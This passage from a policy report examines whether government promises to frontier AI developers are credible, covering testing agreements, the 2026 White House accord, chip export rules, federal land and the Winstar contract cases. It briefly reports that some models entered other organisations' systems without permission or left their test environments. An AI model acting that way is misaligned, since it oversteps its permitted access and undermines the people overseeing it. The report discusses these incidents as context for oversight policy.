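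Secrecy makes such changes harder to detect. The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they announced on time that it was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Gao reports that officials went through it with more than a dozen companies on 4 August. They told the companies that for now it would cover only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the White House still had not published it.

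The cyber benchmark should be kept secret because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. That reason does not apply to the review procedure, such as how long a review lasts and who decides. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules so that everyone could see when a government broke them. If the procedure is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is following it, so the government can break it without losing reputation.

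### Joint pledges

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies would have internal and external testers check their models for cyber and biological dangers, and would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would also share safety findings with one another and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Other companies made similar commitments that September.

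Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its word. They also doubted that the commitments would have much force without new legislation. The change of president in 2025 did not cancel the commitments, because the companies had made them, not the government.

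Trump obtained a pledge of his own on 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
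2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer responds to recent events. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that some of their models left their test environments.

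Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards, but the accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, at least at first, what the auditor measures.

The accord says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required". A developer cannot take this as a promise that Congress will turn the four layers into law, or that the government will add nothing to them.

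The published terms contain no promise by the government. Trump signed the accord, but its text commits only "each of our companies". It does not limit new duties, protect the companies from state law or give them access to compute, and a good audit earns no legal benefit. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord includes no protection against such suits.

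In return for their pledges, the companies may have informally expected the government to hold off on regulating AI. Trump praised the accord as "self-policing" and, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports, ruled out federal AI regulation. If that was the bargain, it lasts only as long as the president finds it useful. Several signatories had asked for federal rules, so it's unclear how much they valued his restraint.

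Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista found that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for its work, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. The task force also agreed there to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

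Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that under its charter the task force will still rely mainly on industry to manage risk. But Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Signatories of a voluntary accord could therefore face a proposal for compulsory duties within five months of signing. The White House can extend the task force or hand its work to an agency. Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

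On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and set the first deadlines for implementing the accord. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

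The reported terms include no penalty for missing a deadline. They also let each company set its own minimum standards, and the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for those standards. Still, the dates make the accord easier to judge than the pledges of 2023. A journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that says no would be admitting that it missed the deadline. The auditor's findings may stay private, since the reported terms do not require anyone to publish them. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims, could in principle pursue a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but not one that openly abandoned the accord.

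### Testing agreements

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which agencies commonly use for cooperation they do not expect a court to enforce.

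The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's main work hardly changed, and it still tests advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

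On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Meta, which signed the accord in September, was not among the companies NIST named.

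The two older agreements continued, but NIST says it renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The centre itself has been less stable. The administration pushed out its director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Washington Post* reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. The centre is also not independent of the president, and it has no permanent basis in law because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give it one.

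### Why the testing continued

The new administration ended Biden's reporting duty on its first day but kept his testing agreements, though both gave officials information about powerful models. One difference is that the duty was compulsory, while the agreements applied only to companies that had chosen to sign. Companies could object to the duty, and it was an obvious target for a president who had promised to remove regulation. The government's gain from ending the agreements (G in the earlier condition for reputation) was close to zero, so even a modest yearly benefit was enough to keep them going.

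The government also had uses for the testing that were independent of Biden's aims. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the renamed centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suited an administration intent on competing with China. Liu (2026) describes a shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security. A testing team can work on either with much the same staff and methods, whereas an office that enforced one administration's rules would have had little to do under the next.

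The developers' motives are less clear. They may value outside tests of dangerous capabilities, or simply want good relations with officials. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement while it was in court with the government over a Pentagon decision against it. Perhaps both sides kept the testing separate from that dispute, or perhaps Anthropic could not risk another dispute with the government.

Rising capability better explains why testing expanded than why it survived the change of government. Mondaq attributes the June 2026 order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But Anthropic announced Mythos only in April 2026, when the testing agreements had already lasted more than a year under Trump. The agreements more likely lasted through 2025 because they imposed few burdens and served shared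 interests. This inference rests on one change of government and two agreements, neither of which required the new administration to give up anything it wanted.

A developer can reasonably expect some part of the American government to keep wanting to test its models, so staff and secure systems for such tests are a fairly safe investment. But the terms may change, and the tests may not protect the developer from government action. Anthropic had a testing agreement with one part of the Commerce Department when another part forced its models offline.

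Many commentators conclude that only Congress can provide stability. Steidler, in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, predicts that without a law some developers will get around the voluntary framework and later presidents will revoke it. Frazier and Rozenshtein agree that stability has to come from Congress, but they still wanted Trump to sign the May draft. Without an order, they argue, officials would get access to models through back channels on terms that varied by case, and a serious cyberattack would then lead to hasty, excessive rules. Orders are also faster than legislation, as Trump signed his within about two months of the Mythos announcement, while Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models by December.

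Weak voluntary commitments can still delay stronger regulation. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether such commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation and strong internal risk management, which suggests that pledges and bills can develop together. But Trump has used the accord to argue that companies should police themselves. If the companies meet their milestones in January, opponents of the bill will have a better case for keeping the arrangement voluntary.

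## Promises of chips, sites, power and public computers

Developers give up little under testing agreements and gain little from them. Compute access is worth far more to them, but governments can withdraw some forms of it much more easily than others. The table compares what each side has at stake.

| Form of access | What the developer sinks | What the government keeps | How easily the government can withdraw |
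|---|---|---|---|
| **Export licence or trusted-user status** | A data centre abroad, its security systems and its customer contracts | The power to refuse, revoke or add conditions, and to restrict the use of delivered chips | Very easily, by a new rule or a letter |
| **Time on a public machine, or funding for one** | Staff time and software for a user; a building for a host | The machine, its budget and the choice of users | Easily before construction; later by cutting the running budget |
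| **Lease of public land** | Buildings, power plant and cabling that cannot move | The land and the terms of the lease | Easily before signing; afterwards it may owe damages |
| **Grid connection** | Land, deposits, substations and the data centre itself | Control of the queue and of emergency cuts | Easy to delay, hard to undo |

Timing matters as much as legal form. A government loses little by canceling a planned lease or computer, but it rarely has a reason to close a finished site or computer. Chips are different because American export rules still apply after delivery.

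### Trusted status for data centres abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may export advanced American AI chips. Once BIS has vetted a buyer and granted it "validated end-user" status, suppliers can ship it certain items without applying for a licence each time. The programme covered only China and India until 2 October 2024, when BIS opened it to data centres in other countries where AI chip exports required a licence. The expansion excluded countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

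Operators had to accept close supervision in return. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required applicants to list current and potential customers and to describe their cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains. The host country's government had to give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. After approval, the operator had to admit American inspectors and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how they used the computing power.

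The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted exports to trusted buyers to be "quick and reliable", but its regulation made their trusted status "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation entirely or in part". That clause set no notice period, did not list permitted grounds and offered no compensation. A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments decided which companies to add or remove. All four departments answer to the president, though consulting them may slow a hasty removal.

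The regulation protected operators better if Washington loosened its controls. If an item stopped needing a licence, the operator was automatically released from the conditions attached to it. The public therefore had no assurance that the security measures would outlast the licence requirement.

Under the older branch of the programme, the US government has withdrawn this status from companies that had already built plants. In October 2023 BIS gave the South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their plants in China. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that this permission would end on 31 December. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing. BIS said it intended to license the plants' existing operations but not expansion or upgrades, and it expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

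By the start of 2026 the three companies had annual licences instead. Their plants kept running, so the immediate loss was small, but the companies had much less assurance about the future. Suppose a plant needs ten years to recover an investment and each annual renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success. With the first year's licence in hand, the chance of winning all nine renewals is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The ban on upgrades also hurts the companies, because chip plants lose value quickly if they cannot modernise. An AI developer with a data centre abroad is in much the same position as these chipmakers.

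### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration announced a far more ambitious exchange of chips for security. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world, with exceptions for allied countries, small orders and trusted companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main amounts in advanced graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI.

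| Buyer | Access under the rule |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | No restriction |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 chips without a licence |
| "Universal" trusted company, based in a close ally or partner | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country outside that group |
| "National" trusted company, based in any other country not "of concern" | Up to 320,000 chips over two years |
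| Everyone else outside the close allies | A shared limit of 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |

BIS also barred universal companies from placing more than 25 per cent of their total computing power outside the close allies, and required American companies to keep at least half in the United States. An American developer with the equivalent of a million chips could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 outside the close allies, but no more than 70,000 in any one non-allied country.

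Under the security conditions, data centres had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats.

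Companies also had to store the weights of the most advanced closed models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. The rule also barred trusted companies from training such models outside the allied countries without permission.

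The safety obligations in the trusted-company terms covered security, reporting and audits, but not testing models for dangerous capabilities. If the government had gone back on the deal, spending on protection against theft would have kept much of its value, but patrols and audits at a site abroad would have been worth much less if the company could no longer get chips for that site.

The White House promised to grant universal status on "a global and enduring basis", but the regulation made the status conditional and revocable. Companies had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between certain countries, and BIS could respond with new licence requirements or conditions. BIS could also withdraw the status in one country or worldwide for non-compliance. Even a company that had met every condition could lose its status in a country if that country's government or the US government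 ended the agreement between them.

The offer lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and the Commerce Department promised a replacement.

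Companies that had begun to prepare lost the planned route to trusted status when the rule was withdrawn. But many in the industry had opposed the rule and welcomed its withdrawal, which freed them from worldwide limits as well as security duties. BIS (2025) had given companies a year, until January 2026, to meet the main terms on data-centre security, model weights and staff vetting. Companies that had postponed this work therefore never had to do it, much as firms that put off preparing for Europe's high-risk rules benefited when those rules were delayed.

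### Chip rules at the end of 2026

The promised replacement took 18 months. Until then, the old text stayed in the regulations, but officials did not enforce it. An unofficial copy from August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still contains the terms for trusted data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty about which parts remained valid, because some had restated earlier guidance. An instruction not to enforce a rule is a particularly weak promise because a later official can withdraw it without changing the law.

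On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain AI chips bound for China and Macau. The rule put the previous month's H200 decision into practice. Officials now judge each application separately, so a Chinese buyer may be approved but has no right to approval. Shipments of a product to China and Macau are limited to half the volume that customers receive for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

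The next major change, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026, tightened the rules by controlling remote access, the practice of renting computing power from chips in someone else's data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

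It formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on exporting model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both report that it also ended validated end-user status for data centres, just over two years after BIS created it. The 2024 rule that created the status was expected to produce only about ten applications, so few companies are likely to have lost an approval. Operators that had planned to use the programme lost the option of a single advance approval.

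Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between linked sites. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule had allowed more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

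The rule also affects companies that already have their chips. A data centre that was serving covered customers above the limit before the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If it does not, BIS may restrict its future supplies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator may need permission even if it imported its chips for an approved purpose and only later changed customers. Early delivery of chips therefore only partly protects a developer.

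This looks like hold-up, because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to export rules. A company could have relied on that advice when it built a data centre and signed customers. BIS now claims that an existing rule has always applied to some of these arrangements, for example where a Chinese company was the main remote user. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls several of these claims contestable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access and Congress did not pass it.

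But the government had a serious reason for the change, because Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy, which defeated much of the purpose of the controls. Washington had also tightened its chip rules repeatedly since October 2022, so careful operators could have expected this gap to close. The old advice was an interpretation that BIS could revise, and companies that treated it as a lasting promise took a considerable risk. BIS's decision to apply the new reading to deals that companies made before it published the rule may be harder to defend.

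Some companies still have favoured access to advanced chips. Suppliers need licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They are exempt if they report each month and the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. An American developer with a data centre in Malaysia has easier access to chips than a local rival. But WilmerHale found no exemption from the remote-access controls for data centres that American companies run, so the developer still has to monitor its customers. Holland & Knight describes a separate exception in the United Arab Emirates for deals that involve only preapproved entities.

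### Federal land

A government that owns land can offer developers a site and ask for safety measures in the lease. President Biden tried to do this with Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, which told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where private companies could build large AI data centres. The order set deadlines of the end of June 2025 for choosing developers and the end of 2027 for having the data centres in operation.

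Developers building on government sites would pay the full cost of construction and bring enough new clean power to match their needs. They would have to meet security standards for the buildings, equipment and model weights, and assess what the models they developed there meant for national security. The last condition came close to a direct exchange of compute access for testing. A developer would have spent billions of dollars on structures it could not move, on land it leased from the government.

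President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318. The new order also offers federal land and faster permits, but projects qualify mainly by size. A data-centre project can qualify with at least $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. The new order dropped Biden's clean-power requirement and his conditions on model security and national-security assessment. On 24 July the Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

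Developers probably lost little from the change. The Energy Department was still collecting ideas from companies in April, so few had reason to spend much beyond planning. Developers kept the prospect of using federal sites and no longer had to accept the conditions. The public lost some assurance about the models that would be trained at those sites.

### Power and the grid

Developers depend on more than one government for electricity. State and local authorities decide whether to approve many power plants and transmission lines, while utilities and grid operators manage the queue for connections. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that new power plants typically wait four to six years for approval to connect. New transmission projects, including interstate ones, have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. The president can promise to speed up federal permits,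 but a state regulator can still delay the line that a data centre needs.

The terms for connecting to the grid can change, as they have in Texas. In 2025 the state legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which set stricter requirements for new users that need 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for studies and show that their projects are serious, and grid operators can cut their power in an emergency. In August 2026 Texas paused data-centre connections.

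A pause does most harm to developers that have bought land and ordered equipment but are still waiting for power. Their money is already sunk, and an idle data centre earns nothing. Developers already connected to the grid may even benefit if their competitors have to wait. A developer can reduce the risk by contracting for power before it builds or by building its own generators, but Anthropic notes that states generally require separate approval for power plants that serve a site directly.

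The federal government could take some of these decisions away from states. Anthropic suggested that the Energy Department use its existing authority to enter transmission partnerships, which can avoid lengthy state reviews. It also proposed that officials could require grid connections for projects critical to national security. These measures might protect a developer from a state reversing its decisions, but they would make the developer more dependent on the president.

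### Public computers in Britain and Europe

Governments can also build computers themselves or help pay for them. The British government planned an exascale machine, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second, at the University of Edinburgh. In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved the £800 million project along with £500 million for a national pool of AI computers. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. By then the university had spent about £31 million on a building for the machine.

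In June 2025 the same government announced up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, so the university's building may serve its purpose after all. Researchers who had planned work around the first machine still lost ten months. The government broke its promise before the computer existed, when cancelling could save most of the cost. The university had poor grounds to build, because the ministerial announcement had no money behind it in the budget.

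The European Union's plan for AI gigafactories spreads the cost more widely. Each gigafactory is a computing centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. In July it proposed that the Union pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment and that the host countries contribute at least as much. Private investors would have to supply much of the rest.

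Shared funding makes it harder for one government to cancel a finished centre, because the other governments and the investors would object. It also means a project can stall if any funder withholds its share at the start. Private investors bear more of the risk here than in Edinburgh, where the state planned to pay for the machine. They would probably want governments to commit firmly to buying computing time, especially for work that commercial customers would not fund.

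Neither programme is well suited to influencing the safety practices of the largest developers. Public computers mainly help universities and smaller companies that cannot afford their own. These users would lose more than the largest developers if the government withdrew access, but they are less likely to train the most dangerous models.

### Developers that buy their own compute

The leading developers buy or rent most of their computing power from private suppliers. An American company needs no export licence to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas, and it can raise far more money than public programmes have offered. On this view, governments have little compute access to offer frontier developers or withdraw from them.

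The objection is right about public computers and largely right about chips for use within the United States, but it is much weaker on sites and power. In July 2025 Anthropic expected to need a two-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a five-gigawatt one in 2028. It warned that projects of this size had to get their preconstruction approvals by 2026 to be ready by 2028, since construction alone could take two years. The approvals include local zoning, environmental reviews and consent for transmission lines. A developer can pay to speed up some of this work but still needs the permits.

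Developers that expand abroad also need export permission and are then subject to the remote-access rules. The Diffusion Rule would also have limited where they could build, because it required American trusted companies to keep half their computing power at home. The government therefore has the most influence over very large new sites and foreign data centres, and the least over a developer that already has enough capacity running in the United States.

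These kinds of access also differ in how long they give the government influence over a developer. An environmental permit is mostly a one-off decision and is hard to reverse once the data centre is running. That makes it a fairly credible promise to the developer, but the developer can then relax its safety work without losing the site. By contrast, the government can review trusted export status every year and punish a developer that neglects its duties, but it can also use that power to change the terms without good reason.

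Anthropic argued in its report that the executive branch could carry out the proposals without new powers from Congress. That makes them quicker to adopt, which matters when approvals have to arrive within a year or so. But many of them would depend on the decisions of one administration, as both of Biden's schemes did.

### Access in return for safety duties

The two American schemes that most clearly exchanged long-term compute access for safety duties are no longer in force. The Trump administration revoked Executive Order 14141 in July 2025 and formally removed the trusted data-centre programme in November 2026, after leaving the Diffusion Rule unenforced. Current export rules still tie access to duties such as screening customers and reporting shipments, but their main purpose is to keep computing power from China, and they do not reward developers for testing their models.

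The British and European programmes are mainly ways of paying for computers. Developers in the European Union have duties under the AI Act whether or not they train a model at a gigafactory, so access to one is not a reward for accepting those duties. A public body could add safety terms when it allocates computing time, but they would have little effect on a company that can train elsewhere.

In both American cases the new administration wanted to keep expanding access but saw the conditions as a burden. It still offered federal land after the safety terms had been removed, and exports to friendly countries no longer depended on the Diffusion Rule's security standards. Developers have some reason to fear that a government will take their safety work and then withhold the chips, as the November 2026 rule shows for operators abroad. But over these two years the more common failure was that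 the government dropped duties before developers had carried them out.

The conditions on federal sites were easy to revoke because they existed only in an executive order, as the government had not yet signed leases with developers. If it had signed leases containing the security and assessment terms, revoking the order alone would not have released developers from them. The government would have had to renegotiate the leases or waive its rights under them, and developers could have cited the leases if officials later tried to add new demands.

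## Contracts with the government and damages for breaking them

A signed lease on federal land would have let developers sue for money if the government broke it, which they could not do under an executive order. A company also has no claim to damages when officials abandon a policy statement, even if it spent heavily relying on it. Governments are normally immune from suits for damages, but the Tucker Act of 1887 allows companies to bring contract claims against the United States in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. That court seldom orders officials to carry out a contract, so a developer that wins there usually gets money instead of the chips or the site.

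For a contract to exist, each side must give or promise something in exchange, both must intend to be bound, and the official who signs must have legal authority to make the promise. Many written understandings don't meet these requirements. A company that relies on an official without that authority usually has no claim, even if its mistake was reasonable.

### The savings bank cases

The leading American case on promises about future regulation, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), arose from a banking crisis. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained, savings banks had lent money for decades at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than they earned. About 435 of them failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so regulators encouraged healthy banks and outside investors to take them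 over.

The buyers took on debts larger than the assets that came with them. Regulators lacked the cash to cover the difference, so they offered favourable accounting instead. A buyer could record the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", count it towards the capital reserve that every bank had to hold, and write it off over as long as 40 years. Goodwill normally represents the value of a firm's customers and reputation, but in these mergers it represented a loss. Without it, most of the merged banks would have broken the capital rules on their first day.

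| Buyer | What it took over | What regulators agreed to | After the law changed in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Glendale, 1981** | A Florida bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million | Goodwill written off over 40 years | It fell below the new minimum but survived by raising private capital |
| **Winstar, 1984** | A Minnesota bank that would have cost about $12 million to close | $5.6 million in cash, and goodwill written off over 35 years | Regulators seized and liquidated it |
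| **Statesman, 1988** | Four banks in Florida and Iowa | $60 million in cash, $26 million of it counted permanently as capital, and goodwill written off over 25 years | Regulators seized and liquidated it |

Glendale was worth $277 million before its merger. After the merger, it would have been insolvent by about $460 million if the goodwill had not counted. Its main agreement did not mention goodwill, but it incorporated a regulators' resolution that did. The government argued that such documents merely described regulators' policy at the time. The Court found this implausible, because it would have been irrational for Glendale to stake its existence on a policy that regulators had often changed.

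In 1989 Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required savings banks to hold core capital of at least 3 per cent of their assets. Goodwill no longer counted towards that capital, apart from an allowance that shrank to zero by 1995. More than 500 institutions reported failing at least one of the new capital requirements. Congress had good reason to act, since the old accounting had hidden the industry's weakness and let failing banks keep growing. Members of Congress also knew they were overriding agreements. Representative Dan Rostenkowski, who supported the bill, said the agreements were "not contracts written in stone".

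Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. They left the amounts to the lower courts, where plaintiffs in 122 cases sought $30 billion, according to the Justice Department. The encyclopedia article *United States v. Winstar Corp* reports 13 settlements and judgments worth $1.158 billion by July 2000, some still open to appeal. Glendale eventually won $381 million and the Anchor Savings Bank case produced $356 million, but California Federal won $23 million and at least six plaintiffs got nothing. The last case ended in December 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law.

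These results were poor partly because a bank had to prove what the breach had cost it. Goodwill was never cash, so its face value was a bad measure of the loss, and a bank that would have failed anyway had lost little. An AI developer could similarly struggle to prove what it would have earned from a model it never trained.

### Insurance against a change of law

The government's main defence in *Winstar* was the unmistakability rule, under which courts will not read a contract as surrendering a government's power to legislate unless the contract does so in unmistakable terms. The savings bank agreements contained no such terms, so the government argued that Congress could change the capital rules without paying damages.

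Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, replied that the banks had never claimed that Congress had given up its power to change the law. He cited an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a judge and legal scholar, of a man who promises that it will rain tomorrow. The man cannot make it rain, but he can take the risk and pay if it stays dry. Regulators likewise could not stop Congress from changing the law, but they could agree that the government would bear the cost if it did. Glendale had to obey the new capital rules like every other bank, and it asked only for compensation.

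On this view, the unmistakability rule still applies where payment would amount to an exemption from the new law. For example, refunding a new tax has the same effect as exempting the taxpayer from it. The Court had decided a similar case in 1986, after Congress abolished states' right to withdraw their employees from Social Security, the public pension scheme. California and other plaintiffs sought compensation, but the Court refused because returning their contributions would have freed them from the new law. At the other extreme, a contract to buy food for the army does not limit the government's powers, so the supplier can claim damages without special wording in the contract.

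The government can promise in a contract to pay for the cost of new safety rules. In *Hills Materials v. Rice* (1992), a federal appeals court read a contract to include the safety regulations in force when the parties signed it and to make the government pay the cost of complying with later ones. A developer could ask for a similar clause on AI testing. Congress could still require a new test and the developer would have to run it, but the government would reimburse the expense.

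Souter's opinion is a slightly uncertain foundation for such a clause, because only three other justices joined even its main parts. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three more, saw no real difference between promising not to change the law and promising to pay if it changed. He applied the unmistakability rule and found the regulators' promise clear enough to satisfy it. Justice Stephen Breyer joined Souter but, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, seemed to question whether the rule existed as a separate doctrine. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined most of his opinion.

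A careful drafter would therefore write both the promised treatment and the government's duty to pay if the law changes into the contract. In another savings bank case, *Guaranty Financial Services v. Ryan* (1991), the contract reserved the government's right to change the capital rules without liability, and an appeals court enforced it. The Diffusion Rule's warning that trusted status could be revoked would have made it similarly hard for a developer to claim damages.

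Souter conceded that this kind of insurance can deter needed regulation by making it more expensive. The objection is serious for AI, because officials who had insured several large developers might hesitate to require tests for a newly discovered danger. Souter answered that all regulation has costs and that Congress had knowingly accepted these when it authorised the guarantees. A cap on the payment would reduce the deterrent, but it would also reduce the developer's protection.

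### Sovereign acts

The government also relied on the sovereign acts defence, under which it does not owe damages when a "public and general" measure prevents it from performing a contract. The standard example is *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. Another federal agency then halted all rail freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his order arrived. He recovered nothing, because the halt applied to everyone and would have excused a private seller too.

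Souter wrote that this defence fails when a substantial effect of the new law is to release the government from its own contracts. Only two justices joined him on this point. A fourth justice agreed that the defence would fail anyway, because both sides had foreseen that the capital rules might change and had agreed that the government would bear the risk.

Suppose the Energy Department rents computing time to a developer and, after a serious accident, Congress limits all training runs above a certain size. Because the limit would apply to every company and affect the rental contract only incidentally, the developer would probably recover nothing unless its contract had assigned this risk to the government. If Congress instead cancelled the privileges of companies with federal agreements and left their competitors alone, the government's defence would probably fail.

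### Termination for convenience

Nearly all federal purchasing contracts let the government end them when it decides that doing so is in its interest. The contractor then recovers its costs for the work it has done, a reasonable profit on that work and the expense of winding up, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. In 1963, in a case about army housing in Louisiana, the Court of Claims read such a clause into a contract that had left it out. Contractors can challenge a termination made in bad faith, but bad faith is hard to prove.

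This clause can turn a ten-year promise into a series of short ones. Its effect depends heavily on the type of agreement. If the government buys safety tests from a developer, the clause will almost certainly apply. A lease of land or a guarantee under a special statute can leave it out or make the government pay more for leaving early.

### Spending limits and the Judgment Fund

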